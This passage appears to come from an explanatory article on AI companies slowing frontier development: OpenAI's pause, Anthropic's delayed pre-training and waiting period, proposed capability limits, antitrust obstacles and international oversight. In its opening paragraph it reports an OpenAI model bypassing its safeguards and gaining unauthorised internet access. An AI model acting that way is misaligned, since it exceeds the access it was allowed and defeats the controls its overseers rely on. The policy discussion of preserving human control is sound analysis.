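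Both companies then slowed some of their own development. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI later said the pause had set it back relative to its competitors. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had postponed the start of its next model's pre-training, the stage at which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, until January. It said no security incident had prompted the delay.

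Anthropic also began testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days. If a company produced such a model every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 8%, and a 90-day wait by at most half. The effect would be smaller because researchers could keep using older models during the wait.

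These decisions are evidence that competition doesn't force every company to go as fast as it can. But they restrained only some of the companies' work. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects during the delay and, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in the same month it announced the delay. Both companies said they meant to slow development, not stop it. In his second essay, Amodei called a complete halt hard to achieve and undesirable.

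Critics also doubted that Anthropic was reducing competitive pressure overall. Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts responsible practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. He added that a company doesn't have to be in first place to set a good example. That is a fair point, though the example of a company that fell far behind might get less attention.

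### Why the slowdown may not last

Leading companies can pause most easily while they are still ahead. Suppose two firms are six months ahead of a third. If both slow to half speed and the third doesn't slow, they can work more carefully for a year before it catches up. The decision is harder when the third firm is about to overtake them, and a six-week delay is weak evidence of what they would do then.

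The pauses were meant to give the companies time to improve security and alignment, so the companies would have less reason to wait if alignment were solved. An agreement to preserve human control would have to last after AI had become safe for each company to use, when they would lose the most by holding back and restraint would seem least necessary.

One proposal from OpenAI does address that situation. On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that people could lose control even of an AI designed to follow instructions, if it became too clever for them to understand. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and raising the limit as safeguards improve. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) points to the difficulty of relying on voluntary measures, quoting Amodei's view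 that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. The article's Chinese edition, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, says that OpenAI didn't specify what part governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

Companies would also need a common way to measure how intelligent a model is. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Without a shared measure, each company could believe that it was under the limit and its rivals were over it.

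Amodei's proposed law would give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, which could help with this. But the evaluators would face the same volume of AI work that human reviewers already can't keep up with. The law would also let the authorities block the training or release of a model that didn't meet safety standards. This is closer to what Assadi means by strong coordination, because it would bind companies that didn't want to take part.

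A law may also be necessary to make a joint slowdown legal. UA.News reports that competitors who agreed on their own to slow down together might be breaking the laws against cartels, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Suspecting a cartel would not be absurd, because each new model costs more to build than the last and the companies could all save money by agreeing to build fewer. But each would gain even more by breaking the agreement while the others kept to it.

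Political support for such a law was uncertain. President Trump responded sceptically to the calls for a slowdown in September. Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, also disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. His company earns its money by supplying AI data centres, and its cooperation would be important to a plan like Aguirre's.

Legislators also move slowly, as Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from a proposal to a law in force. AI's abilities have grown so quickly that a law could be out of date before it took effect. Amodei's proposal partly allows for this by letting regulators extend the waiting period without a new law.

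Even a strict American law would not bind developers in other countries. Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. To sustain a slowdown, such a body would have to detect secret training and penalise governments as well as companies. Its members would also have to stay even if they thought they could win by leaving.
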